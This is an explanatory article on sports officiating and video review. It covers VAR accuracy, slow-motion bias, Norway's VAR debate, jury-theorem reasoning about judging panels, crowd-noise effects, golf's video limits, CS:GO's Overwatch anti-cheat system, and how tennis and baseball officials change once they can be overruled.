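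There was unusually little reason to trust the initial call. According to IANS's *Pro Ref admits VAR error over Viktor Gyokeres' handball in Arsenal-City clash* (2026), which draws on a BBC report, Brooks didn't have a clear view and said only that the ball had "possibly" hit a hand. If he was unsure whether he saw the contact, he can't have seen much about the position of the arm. England could have treated Brooks's doubt as a reason to send him to the monitor. Very little playing time was left, and the delay would have mattered very little compared with the importance of the call.

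### Does the referee really decide?

The referee formally always has the last word, but people suspect that in practice he follows the VAR. In an exchange of views with Akdeniz, a fellow editor at the results site Flashscore, Harry Dunnett argues that referees almost always do what the VAR recommends, probably because it shields them from criticism. He gives no figures to support this claim.

Shortly before the 2018 men's World Cup final, FIFA's president, Gianni Infantino, said that 19 reviews in 62 matches had led to 16 changed decisions, so the initial call stood three times. Some of those reviews concerned facts and didn't involve the monitor, so the count doesn't quite measure how often a referee looks at the monitor and disagrees. It is also too small and too old to show much about referees in 2026.

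Even a complete count of changed calls would be hard to interpret, because a referee can change most calls without deferring to the VAR. Suppose VARs recommend 100 reviews, and the original call was wrong in 95 of them. A referee who judges each replay for himself, and is right 90% of the time, would change an average of 85.5 of the wrong calls and 0.5 of the five correct ones, or 86 in total. A referee who always follows the recommendation would change all 100. If VARs and referees were more accurate, the independent referee's total would also approach 100, so the two referees' totals would be similar.

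The two referees would differ in the five cases in which the VAR was wrong, where the independent one corrects 4.5 of the mistakes and the obedient one corrects none. A league could test this in training by showing referees a mix of sound and mistaken recommendations, and showing other referees the same clips without any recommendation. If referees changed far more calls when they knew that the VAR had recommended a change, the recommendation itself would be influencing them.

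Obeying isn't necessarily a bad policy, though. In this example the obedient referee ends up with five wrong decisions, all of them spoilt right calls. The independent one ends up with ten: he leaves 9.5 wrong calls standing and spoils half a right call. If the two kinds of mistake are equally bad, the referee would do better to obey. His independence pays only when

9.5 × a + 0.5 × b < 5 × b

which means that spoiling a right call has to be more than about 2.1 times as bad as leaving a wrong one. A league that sets a high bar presumably believes something like this, so it also has a reason to want referees who disagree with the VAR. The best referee would do neither of these things. He would treat the recommendation as evidence and give it more weight when his own view of the replay was unclear.

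A referee at the monitor doesn't have a fully independent view. He knows that a colleague thinks he made a serious mistake, he sees footage that the video team selected, and tens of thousands of people are watching him. Football Video Support, the cheaper system in which coaches request reviews, removes some of this pressure. The referee studies the replays with only an operator to help him, and he doesn't need to find a clear and obvious error, according to Sportal.bg. England will try it in the EFL Trophy, a cup for lower-league clubs, from January. Comparing how often referees change their calls under the two systems will be misleading, because coaches will probably request reviews of many hopeless cases that a VAR would have let go.

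### What slow motion does to a judgement

Slow motion helps a referee at the monitor find the point of contact, but it may also make an act look more deliberate. Caruso, Burns and Converse tested this in *Slow motion increases perceived intent* (2016). In four experiments, 1,610 people watched either surveillance footage of a real killing or broadcast replays of violent contact in American football, at normal speed or slowed down. Those who saw the slow version judged the act more intentional.

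This was partly because slow motion made people feel that the person they were watching had more time to act, even when they knew how much time had really passed. A clock on the screen therefore wouldn't solve the problem. In four further experiments with 2,737 people, Caruso and colleagues showed participants both speeds, which reduced the effect but didn't remove it.

Those participants weren't referees, who might have learned to allow for slow motion. In *The impact of video speed on the decision-making process of sports officials* (2018), Spitz, Moors and colleagues tested 88 elite football referees from five European countries. The referees judged 60 incidents from international matches, either in real time or in slow motion, and the researchers compared their answers with reference decisions by experts. The referees correctly judged whether there was a foul, and what kind of free kick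 or penalty it deserved, 61% of the time at normal speed and 63% in slow motion, a difference too small to mean anything. But they punished fouls more severely when they saw them in slow motion.

So the same footage can be harmless for one part of a decision and misleading for another. The VAR protocol also recommends slow motion for judging positions and contact, but normal speed for judging how forceful a challenge was or whether it was an offence at all. This seems sensible, although the later experiments by Caruso and colleagues suggest that a normal-speed replay may not fully undo the impression left by a slow one. A VAR could show the normal-speed version first and slow it down only to answer a specific question, such as whether the studs touched the ankle. Leagues would still have to test whether the order makes a difference.

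A still image removes the movement altogether. For this reason, Norwegian coaches thought stills gave a false picture of the offence and opposed using them to judge yellow and red cards, according to *Utredning av VAR i norsk fotball* (2024), the report of a working group on VAR led by Raymond Johansen.

The 61% agreement rate also suggests a limit to what any review of a foul can achieve. Elite referees watched selected clips, with no crowd or physical fatigue, and still disagreed with the experts about two times in five. Part of that gap must be error, and part must come from reasonable referees seeing fouls differently.

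### Does VAR make decisions more accurate?

The best evidence probably comes from comparing decisions on the same incidents before and after the VAR got involved. *Video assistant referees (VAR)* (Spitz, Wagemans and colleagues, 2021) makes this comparison across 2,195 competitive matches in 13 countries. The share of correct decisions rose from 92.1% to 98.3%, which means the share of wrong ones fell by nearly four-fifths. Because both figures come from the same incidents, a change in the quality of referees or matches can't explain the improvement. The figures do depend on someone judging which decisions were correct, which is easy for most offsides and much harder for fouls.

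The Premier League's figures support the same conclusion. The league judged 86% of on-field decisions in the first 25 rounds of 2024–25 to be correct before VAR. According to Sportal.bg, VAR corrected an average of 113 wrong decisions a season in its first seven seasons, or about three per round. Last season there were 25 VAR errors.

Only some of last season's 25 VAR errors made things worse, because a missed intervention leaves the match as it would have been without VAR. By the eleventh round of this season, the grading panel had counted six VAR errors, of which four were missed interventions and two were unjustified ones. If last season's errors divided in the same way, about eight of the 25 were unjustified interventions, compared with a typical 113 corrections. VAR would then correct about 14 calls for every one it put at risk. Leaving delay aside, it would do more harm than good only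 if spoiling a right call were more than roughly 14 times as bad as leaving a wrong one.

Delay doesn't change the balance of benefits and drawbacks much if only the time lost is counted. Last season's delays averaged 46 seconds a match over 380 matches, or just under five hours in total. That is about two and a half minutes for each of the 113 corrected calls.

But the panel counts a missed intervention as a VAR error only if the referee's mistake was clear enough to pass the bar. The penalty at Sunderland didn't pass, so it isn't counted, although all five panel members thought the referee had got it wrong. A league could therefore reduce its VAR errors by raising the bar, even though more wrong decisions would stand. A better measure would be the share of final decisions that the panel thinks are right, whatever the bar.

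### Norway and the case for abolition

People want more from football than accurate calls, and Norway's clubs have come closest to giving up some accuracy. Norway introduced VAR in its men's top division, the Eliteserien, in 2023. In the summer of 2024, a match between Rosenborg and Lillestrøm was abandoned because supporters threw fishcakes, tennis balls and smoke bombs, according to the BBC's *Norway's FA defends VAR despite club opposition*. In January 2025, the clubs in the top two divisions voted 19–13 against VAR, according to the Associated Press' *Norwegian soccer clubs vote to drop VAR, setting up decision in March*.

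The final decision belonged to the Norwegian federation's annual meeting that March, where delegates voted 321–129 to keep VAR, according to Flashscore's *Norwegian clubs decide not to scrap VAR after all following heated debate*. Lower-level clubs decided the result, although VAR rarely affects their own matches.

The campaign resumed in late September 2026, when Lillestrøm contacted other clubs. Brann and Viking joined, according to Brann's *Går sammen i nytt initiativ mot VAR*. B.T.'s *Norske klubber gør klar til ny kamp om VAR* (2026) reports that 19 clubs had signed a proposal to end VAR by 27 November, and that the federation will consider it at its annual meeting in March 2027. Norway hasn't abolished VAR, and the clubs that want to may lose again.

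Rosenborg's chairman, Odd Einar Landsem, says in Flashscore's *19 Norwegian clubs submit VAR bid* that the clubs aren't against technology in principle but that VAR "simply does not work well enough at the moment". Bodø/Glimt, one of the league's strongest clubs, disagrees. The federation wants to keep improving VAR and has been working towards semi-automated offside for the 2027 season now that the cost has fallen.

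Landsem's complaint has practical grounds. Norway's VAR used video at 25 frames a second when the working group reported in 2024. At the sprinting speeds in the earlier offside example, an attacker and a defender could move 40 cm relative to each other between frames. Bjørnar Posse Sandboe, a camera specialist who also chairs a supporters' group, redrew the lines on published offside images and got different results. The league used six cameras, one more than FIFA's minimum, but the suppliers warned that even 40 can miss things. In 2021, planners estimated running costs of 18.5 million kroner a year for 240 matches, or about 77,000 kroner a match.

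Better equipment might answer these objections, but it wouldn't satisfy everyone. In a survey for the working group, 41% of VAR's opponents rejected it on principle, while 52% were open to an improved version. Opponents greatly value the spontaneity of watching a match. Among football followers who had been to a stadium in the past year, 34% were against VAR, compared with 14% of those who hadn't. The two groups may differ in other ways, but VAR does disrupt the match more for people in the stands, who wait without replays or commentary and can't be sure a goal will count until the check is over.

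The strongest part of the case for abolition is that checks can spoil the celebration of a goal, a loss that recorded delays don't measure. A ten-second check that confirms the goal adds almost nothing to the recorded delay, but it can still spoil the celebration. Since the VAR checks every goal, this affects supporters when the goal is correct as well as in the few cases where officials change the call. If the loss is large enough, a league can reasonably decide that it outweighs the benefit of 113 corrected calls a season.

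The claim that VAR should go because it misses so much is weaker. Sportal.bg points out that without VAR, Brooks would have given no penalty and Arsenal against City would still have finished 2–2. Premier League clubs apparently found the corrections worth having, since they voted 19–1 to keep VAR when Wolverhampton Wanderers proposed abolishing it in 2024.

In the exchange by Dunnett and Akdeniz, Tolga Akdeniz argues for abolishing VAR and keeping only goal-line technology and automated offside. He objects that nobody can say where "clear and obvious" begins, because a decision that looks 50–50 to one person looks 70–30 to another. That objection to the phrase is fair, but a league could narrow the disagreement by publishing example clips and stating roughly how sure a VAR should be. His proposal would leave wrongly awarded penalties and missed violent fouls uncorrected, including some errors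 that hardly anyone would dispute. It also wouldn't fully restore the spontaneity that Norwegian supporters miss, because an offside check could still cancel a goal they had already celebrated.

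## Decide when a panel or crowd should count

With VAR, more officials review an incident, but one referee still makes the decision. A sport could instead ask several judges or thousands of spectators to report incidents that the officials missed, supply evidence, or vote on the verdict.

Reporting and voting have very different requirements. The spectator who pointed out Fonseca's shot at the French Open was reporting, while a boxing judge votes. If one spectator in 10,000 sees a ball land out, her report is useful as long as an official checks it, even if everyone else was looking elsewhere. If all 10,000 voted, the other 9,999 would outvote her.

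### Five judges against one

The case for voting rests on a theorem that the French mathematician Condorcet published in 1785. It applies to a question with two possible answers, one of them correct. Every voter must have the same chance of being right, that chance must be above 50%, and the voters must be right or wrong independently of each other. A majority is then right more often than a single voter, and its chance of being right rises towards certainty as the group grows. (The theorem uses odd group sizes to avoid ties.)

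For five judges who are each right with probability p, the chance that at least three of them are right is

10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵

The terms are the probabilities that exactly three, four and five judges are right, and the 10 and the 5 count the ways to choose those judges. If p is 0.8, the terms are 0.205, 0.410 and 0.328, so the majority is right about 94% of the time. With three such judges the figure is about 90%, and with seven it is about 97%.

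By the same arithmetic, a majority of judges who are usually wrong does worse than one of them alone. If each of the five is right 40% of the time, their majority is right 32% of the time. Unequal ability can also cancel the benefit of a group, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) treats it as the main threat to the idea that larger groups decide better. A judge who is right 90% of the time does better alone than with two colleagues who are each right 60% of the time, because a majority of the three is right 79% of the time.

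Independence is harder to achieve. Judges who vote in secret can't copy each other, but they may all have watched the same replay. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that shared evidence leads them to make the same mistakes even if they never speak.

A simple model shows how much this reduces a panel's accuracy. Each judge is right in 80% of all incidents, but in 10% of incidents the replay is misleading and fools every judge. In the other 90%, the judges make mistakes independently, and each must be right 0.8 ÷ 0.9 = 89% of the time. A majority of five is right in 98.8% of those incidents, which is 0.9 × 98.8% = 89% of all incidents.

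| Incidents in which the replay fools everyone | One judge | Majority of five | Very large panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 94% | Nearly 100% |
| 5% | 80% | 92% | 95% |
| 10% | 80% | 89% | 90% |
| 15% | 80% | 85% | 85% |
| 20% | 80% | 80% | 80% |

In the bottom row the judges share all their mistakes, so four extra judges add nothing. In the 10% row, a thousand judges would barely improve on five. A second camera angle would probably help more, because it could correct the shared mistakes that extra votes can't.

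Discussion helps if the judges saw different things, because each can tell the others what they missed. If they all watched the same replay, they have little to tell each other, and a confident colleague may sway the rest. A league could get more out of a five-person panel by showing the judges different angles and collecting their answers before they talk.

The theorem also assumes that a correct answer exists before anyone votes. Reasonable referees disagree on many fouls, and where no correct answer exists, a majority vote can't find one. A vote still makes the decision depend less on which referee is on duty, which may be reason enough to hold one.

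### Dropping the highest and lowest marks

Gymnastics judges give marks instead of yes-or-no votes, so the sport has to combine numbers. Each execution judge gives a mark from 0 to 10 in steps of 0.1. With a plain average, one extreme mark can shift the score. A trimmed mean leaves out the highest and lowest marks before averaging, and a median uses the middle mark.

In a hypothetical panel, four judges give a routine 8.8, 9.0, 9.0 and 9.1. A fifth thinks it deserves 8.9 but gives it 9.5 because the gymnast is a compatriot. That raises the plain average by 0.12, from 8.96 to 9.08. It raises the trimmed mean by about 0.07, because the 9.5 is dropped but the 9.1 now counts. The median remains 9.0. Raising the 9.5 to 10 would change neither the trimmed mean nor the median. However, the median produces more ties.

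Heiniger and Mercier (2018), in *National Bias of International Gymnastics Judges during the 2013-2016 Olympic Cycle*, measured how much judges favour gymnasts from their own country. They used marks from 21 competitions, including the Rio Olympics, and treated the panel's median mark as the true quality of each routine. They adjusted for judges who are strict or generous with everyone, then measured any bonus that judges gave their compatriots. They expressed this bonus as a fraction of an average judge's usual error, because judges agree more closely about excellent routines than about mediocre ones.

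In men's artistic gymnastics, the bonus judges gave their compatriots averaged 0.43 of the usual judging error. Among the top eight in finals it rose to 0.68, or between 0.06 and 0.15 points. The figures for women's artistic gymnastics were 0.28 and 0.55. Trampoline and acrobatic gymnastics showed no national bias, and judges did not clearly mark down their compatriots' closest rivals in any discipline. But some individual judges gave their compatriots a bonus of two to three times the usual error.

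The federation keeps gymnasts' compatriots off the panels for single-apparatus finals where it can, and only 4 of the 740 performances in those finals had a judge from the gymnast's own country. All-around finals, in which gymnasts compete on every apparatus, need too many judges to exclude compatriots. When Heiniger and Mercier removed the compatriots' marks, the ranking changed in 42% of the all-around finals, but the medallists changed in only one. Some of those changes may not reflect bias, since removing any mark can reorder gymnasts whose scores are almost level.

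They doubted that larger panels would help, because the extra judges might be less accurate and more of them would be compatriots. For all-around finals, they recommended leaving out more of the extreme marks before averaging, or even using the median. In response, the federation's technical coordinator proposed dropping the two highest and two lowest marks in every discipline except trampoline, which already used the median. Heiniger and Mercier also wanted to end the extra weight that "reference judges" had when they disagreed with the panel. One reference judge had raised a compatriot's score by 0.267 points in a final. (The gymnast came last anyway.)

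Trimming doesn't work if most of the panel leans the same way, because the inflated marks then sit in the middle. Earlier research by Eric Zitzewitz, cited by Heiniger and Mercier, found figure skating judges deliberately trading votes to support each other's favourites. Judges can also lean the same way without colluding. *Judging the Judges* (Mercier and Heiniger, 2018) reports that gymnastics judges conform to each other when they get open feedback on the panel's marks. Hiding the marks until every judge has entered one would prevent that with little effort.

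### What a home crowd does to officials

Crowd noise may influence officials, even though spectators have no vote. This is hard to test because teams also play differently at home. *The Impact of Crowd Noise on Officiating in Muay Thai* (Myers and Balmer, 2012) avoided this problem with an experiment at 30 real Thai boxing bouts. Four judges scored each bout from ringside, and two of them, chosen at random, wore noise-cancelling headphones that played white noise.

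The judges who could hear the crowd favoured the home fighter by 0.53 points more than those who couldn't. The winner of a round usually gets 10 points and the loser 9, so half a point matters in a close bout. In four of the 30 fights, the judges who heard the crowd gave the win to the home fighter and the judges with headphones gave it to the visitor. Both groups watched the same fights, so the fighters' performance can't explain the gap. But the experiment produced only 120 scorecards, so the true effect could plausibly be anything from about 0.1 to 1 point.

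The pandemic provided a much larger but less controlled test. Bryson, Dolton and colleagues studied 6,481 football matches from one season in 17 countries, 1,498 of them played without spectators (*Causal effects of an absent crowd on performances and refereeing decisions*, 2021). Referees normally show more yellow cards to the away team. Empty stadiums narrowed that gap by about a third of a card per match, after adjusting for the teams, the referee and the usual crowd size. The scores didn't change significantly.

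Wunderlich, Weigelt and colleagues (2021), in *How does spectator presence affect football?*, found a larger shift in ten European leagues. With spectators, home teams received 0.33 fewer yellow cards a match than their visitors, and without spectators they received 0.15 more. But the home team's lead in shots also fell, from 2.4 a match to 1.0. The teams were evidently playing differently, so some of the change in cards may be due to the players rather than the referees. Bryson and colleagues argue that the referees were responsible, since the scores hardly changed, but football has so few goals that play can change a lot without much effect on the score.

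The studies also disagree about which team's cards changed. Bryson and colleagues found fewer cards for away teams, whereas *No Fans–No Pressure* reports more cards for fouls by home teams and no change for away teams. In Germany, home advantage fell when the crowds left in 2020, but it recovered the next season even though most matches still had no spectators. *During and after COVID-19* (2024) concludes that a change in refereeing is very unlikely to have caused the fall. A bias in cards could still exist, because a third of a yellow card seldom decides a match. Wang and Qin's review of 28 studies, *The impact of crowd effects on home advantage of football matches* (2023), found that referees seem likely to be fairer without crowds. Together with the headphone experiment, this makes a modest bias towards the home side probable.

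A referee might give in to crowd noise to avoid abuse, or treat it as a clue to how bad a foul was. Myers and Balmer describe an earlier experiment in which referees watched fouls from 56 matches with loud or quiet crowd noise. The results supported the second explanation more than the first.

Crowd noise is very weak evidence of a foul. Suppose home fans roar for a penalty after 90% of real fouls in the area and after 80% of fair tackles. By Bayes' rule, a roar raises the probability of a foul from 50% to 90/(90 + 80), or about 53%. The noise may also make officials worse at judging fouls. Sors, Tomé Lourido and colleagues (2019), in *Pressing Crowd Noise Impairs the Ability of Anxious Basketball Referees*, found that very anxious referees judged video clips less well when the crowd noise was more insistent.

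Counting the fans' votes wouldn't make the crowd reliable either. If three-quarters of them support the home team and everyone sides with their own team, then however many fans vote, the majority favours the home team regardless of what happened on the pitch. The supporters share a loyalty, hear each other's reactions and often watch from the same end, so they make almost all the same mistakes, and Condorcet's theorem gives no reason to trust their majority.

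### Golf stops taking viewers' calls

For years, golf fans watching on television could report a possible breach of the rules to a tournament, and officials would look into it. Only a referee or the tournament's committee could rule on it, and their rulings still bind all players under The R&A's *Resolving Rules Issues During Round; Rulings by Referee and Committee*.

In April 2017, Lexi Thompson was leading the ANA Inspiration, a women's golf major, by two shots. After the 12th hole of the final round, she received a four-shot penalty, as National Club Golfer's *Viewer call-ins ended by new R&A and USGA video rules* recounts. A viewer had reported that she put her ball back in slightly the wrong place on a green the day before. Two of the shots were for that breach, and two were for leaving the penalty off her third-round scorecard, although she hadn't known about it. She lost in a play-off.

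The viewer was right about the ball. The report hurt Thompson so much because it arrived after she had signed her scorecard, which doubled the penalty from two shots to four. Without the extra two shots she would have won outright, assuming nobody would have played differently.

Golf's governing bodies, the United States Golf Association (USGA) and The R&A, dealt with the evidence before they dealt with the reports. Their decision of 25 April 2017, announced in the USGA's *New Rules Of Golf Decision Limits Use Of Video Review* (2017), contains two limits on video:

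- Officials disregard a breach that nobody could reasonably have seen with the naked eye, unless the player knew about it anyway. The USGA's example is a golfer in a bunker whose club touches a few grains of sand on the backswing.
- When a player has to judge a position, such as where to replace a ball, officials accept a reasonable judgement even if video later proves it wrong.

The USGA had already been applying the naked-eye test since January 2014 to decide whether a ball at rest had moved. According to theScore's *New rules*, the 2017 decision would have spared Anna Nordqvist the two-shot penalty that took away her chance to win the 2016 US Women's Open, but might not have cleared Thompson. Golf Monthly's *Video Reviews In Golf Limited With Immediate Effect* suggests that Thompson's case falls under the second limit, so it would have depended on whether she had replaced the ball with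 reasonable care.

This is almost the opposite of football's approach at the 2026 World Cup, where a sensor's reading counted although nobody could see the touch on replay. The difference makes sense because golfers, unlike footballers, have to report their own breaches, and they can't report what they had no way of seeing.

From 1 January 2018, tournaments stopped considering viewers' reports and assigned at least one official to monitor the broadcast, according to the announcement Golf Canada published. A new local rule removed the two extra shots for leaving a penalty off the scorecard when the player didn't know about it. An official who watches live can raise a problem before the player signs the card, which deals with the delay. But monitoring the broadcast is still unfair to the leaders, because cameras follow them. A golfer in 60th place could make Thompson's mistake without any viewer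 or official noticing.

Video still counts when it shows something a player could have seen with the naked eye, even if he didn't see it. At the Memorial Tournament in July 2020, television footage showed that Jon Rahm's ball had moved slightly when he placed his club near it, and officials gave him a two-shot penalty. The USGA's *Statement on Jon Rahm Ruling at the Memorial Tournament* (2020) explains that the movement was visible at normal speed. Rahm hadn't been watching the ball, but a golfer who was could have noticed. Officials had to judge this from a zoomed-in picture, which makes small movements look easier to see with the naked eye than they are.

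Thompson's case is a good argument for limiting when a report can count, but a weak one against letting spectators make reports. A tournament could have accepted their reports only until the player signed the scorecard. Professional golf could afford to have an official monitor the pictures instead, which also avoided the work of sorting through messages. A smaller competition with nobody to monitor the pictures might still benefit from accepting reports up to a deadline.

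### Counter-Strike lets players decide

In Counter-Strike: Global Offensive, a team shooting game that Counter-Strike 2 replaced in 2023, a crowd of players decided cheating cases. Some players used software that aimed for them or showed them opponents through walls. The game's developer, Valve, had a program to detect such software, but it missed some. Valve therefore set up Overwatch, in which experienced players, known as investigators, watched replays of suspects and judged whether they had cheated.

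At first the suspects were players whom other players had reported. Harvard's *Valve using machine learning and deep learning to catch cheaters on CS:GO*, an essay that cites Valve's blog, reports that investigators convicted only 15–30% of them. It also reports a very low rate of false convictions.

People couldn't watch every match. In a statement quoted by Rock Paper Shotgun, Valve said that there were over a million matches a day, and that a full check would have to cover each one from all ten players' perspectives. Valve built VACnet, a neural network that learned from investigators' past verdicts to spot suspicious play and send the cases to Overwatch. Valve's John McDonald said in 2018 that investigators convicted in 80–95% of those cases, according to PC Gamer's *Valve has 1,700 CPUs working non-stop to bust CS:GO cheaters*.

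The contrast reflects the mix of cases more than the investigators' skill. Investigators who convict 95% of cheats and 1% of honest players will convict 20% of all suspects if 20% are cheats, and 86% if 90% are cheats. VACnet stopped the investigators from spending most of their time on honest players, much as Formula One's software filters cases for its officials.

A high conviction rate may also lead investigators to expect guilt and watch less carefully. The rate would then rise further, which would look like success. Valve could test for this by mixing in replays of players it knew to be honest and counting how many the investigators convicted.

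FastML, a machine-learning site, describes a loop in which investigators' verdicts trained VACnet and VACnet picked cases for investigators. If investigators mistook an unusual but honest style of play for cheating, VACnet could learn to flag it and send them more of the same. It might also never flag a new cheat that looked nothing like the old ones. Valve kept taking players' reports alongside VACnet, which McDonald said let the software learn new kinds of cheating as investigators identified them. In the summary of his talk, McDonald (2018) gives Valve's own figures, claiming that retraining picked up new behaviour within hours and that some types of cheat became a hundred times rarer.

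A teenager called 2Eggs later trained his own AI to act as an investigator. Rock Paper Shotgun's *Teenager identifies over 14,000 CS:GO cheaters with homebrewed AI* reports that it reviewed 14,782 cases over two years and that 14,515 of them, or 98%, ended in a ban "for one reason or another". The article suggests that Valve's software may have been partly responsible. An investigator who voted "guilty" every time would have scored just as well on those cases. If many investigators had run copies of the program, their votes would have looked independent even though the same program produced them all.

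Overwatch is reasonable evidence for letting a crowd vote, though Valve published too little to show how often the verdicts were right. The conditions were also much better than in a stadium, because the investigators were experienced, could study a recording, and were judging somebody else's match. A sport that wanted a voting crowd would need to choose its voters in a similar way and have them vote before seeing anyone else's answer.

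Most players' reports led to no conviction, so treating a report as proof, or counting several reports from one losing team as separate votes, would have punished many honest players. The reports were still useful, because an investigator could dismiss a bad one after watching the replay, and a good one might reveal a cheat that VACnet could not yet detect.

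## Allow for how officials change once they can be overruled

An official who knows that a machine may overrule him can change his own calls. He may take more care because his mistakes will now appear on the stadium screen, or less because somebody else will fix them. He may also be just as careful but favor whichever call would cause less trouble if it were wrong. A league that tests a review system on old footage will miss these changes, because the officials in the footage didn't expect to be overruled.

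Tennis and baseball offer the best evidence because cameras in both sports recorded where the ball went, whether or not a player challenged the call.

### What tennis officials did after 2006

Men's professional tennis first let players challenge line calls in Miami in March 2006. Hawk-Eye had already been tracking some matches for television, so Almog and colleagues could check officials' calls against its measurements both before and after the change. They used 698 men's singles matches from 35 tournaments between 2005 and 2008, 589 with challenges allowed and 109 without. Of the 474,097 bounces, 16,812 landed within 100 mm of a line.

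The tracking records don't include what the officials called, so Almog and colleagues inferred the calls from where the balls landed and who won the point. If a player hit a ball out and still won the point, the officials must have let it go as "in". If every ball landed in and the player who hit last lost the point, an official must have wrongly called "out". Challenge records then showed which initial calls a review had overturned. To check how well they had matched the two sets of records, they watched video of 144 challenges and found they had matched 136 to the right point.

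The researchers compared calls on balls that landed at similar distances from the line, adjusting for speed, score, round and type of tournament. Officials called close balls "in" more often once players could challenge. Among balls that landed up to 20 mm out, the share wrongly called "in" rose by 8.6 percentage points, from about 25%. Among balls that landed up to 20 mm in, the share wrongly called "out" fell by 4.1 points.

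In the stricter of the paper's statistical tests, either change alone could be due to chance. The p-values, which give the probability of a result at least this large if nothing had really changed, were 0.052 and 0.256. The evidence for a shift comes from comparing the two sides of the line. The change just outside was 14.5 points higher than the average change in the two nearest 20 mm bands inside, with a p-value of 0.034.

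Tournaments didn't adopt challenges at random, and nearly all the matches without challenges came before those with them. The records also don't identify the officials. So anything else that made officials call more balls "in" from 2006 would produce the same pattern. A leading official from that time told Almog and colleagues that nobody had instructed umpires to call more balls in, and that their training hadn't changed much. When the comparison was limited to events held both with and without challenges, the gap shrank from 14.5 points to 10.2 and the p-value rose to 0.152. The shift is probably real, but its size is quite uncertain.

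These figures come from the November 2026 revision. A 2024 version, *AI Oversight and Human Mistakes*, also reported that officials made fewer mistakes overall on close calls. In the revision, the share of wrong initial calls within 100 mm of the line is 1.1 percentage points lower with challenges, but the difference isn't statistically significant (standard error 0.8 points).

### Why "out" is the more awkward mistake

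If an official lets a ball go as "in" during a rally and a challenge shows it was out, the player who hit it loses the point and the match moves on. But a wrong "out" call stops the rally, so the chair umpire has to judge whether the opponent could have returned the ball. If not, the player who hit it wins the point. Otherwise, they replay it. Either player may dispute that judgement, starting a second argument.

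An official who only wanted to be overturned less often would have leaned the other way. Challenges corrected 33.8% of the mistaken "in" calls within 100 mm of the line, but only 21.6% of the mistaken "out" calls. If he disliked both kinds of overturn equally, he would call "in" only when he was at least 33.8 ÷ (33.8 + 21.6) = 61% sure. To call "in" at fifty-fifty, he would have to find an overturned "out" about 1.6 times as bad. (These are averages for all mistakes within 100 mm, and the rates may differ for the balls that really leave an official unsure.)

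But officials may just have been learning. Before challenges were allowed, 17.2% of their "out" calls within 100 mm of the line were wrong, compared with 10.8% of their "in" calls. Afterwards, the figures were 13.4% and 11.7%. They had been calling "out" too readily and largely corrected this. Officials who start seeing where the ball landed might well make the same correction even if neither kind of mistake were awkward to put right.

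Officials' later calls in the same match help a little in choosing between these explanations. They called fewer close balls "in" after an overturned "in" and more after an overturned "out". The response to each extra overturned "out" was 8.9 points larger than the response to each extra overturned "in", as expected if awkwardness were the motive. But the difference fell to 4.9 points, and could easily be chance, when Almog and colleagues compared each response with what followed a challenge that upheld the same kind of call. Awkwardness is therefore a plausible motive, but the data don't establish it.

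### What the change in behaviour is worth

A tournament deciding whether to pay for review can badly misjudge the benefit if it counts its officials' past mistakes and works out how many of them challenges would correct, because officials change how they make calls once they can be overruled. The table shows this effect using Almog and colleagues' figures for every 100 balls that land within 100 mm of a line.

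| Per 100 close calls | Mistaken "in" | Mistaken "out" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial errors without review | 5.61 | 8.28 | 13.88 |
| Initial errors with review | 6.19 | 6.27 | 12.47 |
| Errors that review corrected | 2.09 | 1.35 | 3.45 |
| Errors left after review | 4.10 | 4.92 | 9.02 |
| Errors left if officials had not changed | 3.71 | 6.49 | 10.20 |

(Some totals differ by 0.01 from the sum of their parts because of rounding.)

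The last row is a forecast based on past mistakes. It assumes that challenges correct 33.8% of the old "in" errors and 21.6% of the old "out" errors, for a total of 3.68 corrections, leaving 10.20 errors. Only 9.02 actually remained. Review corrected slightly fewer errors than forecast, but officials made fewer to begin with, so the total fell by 4.86 instead of 3.68.

This can change whether a tournament should buy the system. Hawk-Eye cost up to $50,000 a week for each court in 2007. If a court has 25 matches a week with 25 close calls each, that is $80 a close call, or $8,000 for every 100. Suppose each remaining error does $2,000 of harm. The forecast benefit for every 100 close calls is then about $7,400, which is less than the cost, so the tournament turns the system down. But the benefit given how officials actually behave is about $9,700, so the tournament should have bought it.

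The opposite happens if a mistaken "in" does much more harm than a mistaken "out". If the harms are $4,000 and $400, the forecast benefit is 1.89 × 4,000 + 1.79 × 400, or about $8,300, which just covers the cost. But officials who can be overruled make more mistaken "in" calls. The real benefit is therefore (5.61 − 4.10) × 4,000 + (8.28 − 4.92) × 400, or about $7,400, and the tournament loses money. The forecast overstates the benefit once a mistaken "in" is roughly four times as harmful as a mistaken "out".

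In tennis, it is hard to see why one mistake would be ten times as bad as the other, since both can cost a player the point. A large difference is easier to understand in two other cases that Almog and colleagues mention: medical tests, where missing a disease and wrongly diagnosing one can have very different consequences, and criminal trials, where most people think convicting an innocent person is worse than acquitting a guilty one.

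The sums so far also leave out any harm from corrections, although replaying a point doesn't give a player back the winning shot he had already hit. If correcting an error did as much harm as leaving it, the only benefit of review would be that officials made 1.42 fewer initial errors per 100 close calls. Each error would then have to do about $5,650 of harm for review to pay for itself.

These calculations use raw error rates, which don't account for differences between matches. After adjusting for those differences, the change in initial errors could plausibly range from a fall of 2.7 points to a rise of 0.5. The extra benefit in the equal-harm example depends on initial errors falling, so a tournament shouldn't count on it. It could run a trial with real challenges and record the initial calls to see how its own officials respond.

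### Where baseball umpires put the edge of the zone

Baseball has far more data. Lee and colleagues collected 4,114,256 pitches on which 141 umpires had called a ball or a strike, from 2015 to August 2026. To see how umpires treat each edge of the strike zone, they took the 842,456 pitches that passed within three inches of one edge and well away from the corners. They then fitted this curve, leaving aside some adjustments for the batter and the game situation:

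chance of a strike call = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−(d + α) ÷ σ))

Here d is how many inches inside the edge the pitch was, with a minus sign if it was outside. α is how many inches outside the edge the umpire's own boundary lies. If α is 0.5, a pitch half an inch outside the edge has an even chance of being called a strike. σ measures how blurred that boundary is. The larger σ is, the more often the umpire gives similar pitches different calls.

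An umpire can call fewer strikes outside the zone by moving his boundary inward (lowering α) or by calling pitches more consistently (lowering σ), but only the second change makes him better at telling balls from strikes. Suppose α is 0.5 and σ is 0.8, so that he calls a strike on 35% of pitches an inch outside and 78% of pitches half an inch inside. If he moves his boundary to the true edge, so that α is 0, those figures drop to 22% and 65%. If he instead leaves the boundary alone and halves σ, the first figure also drops to 22%, but the second rises to 92%.

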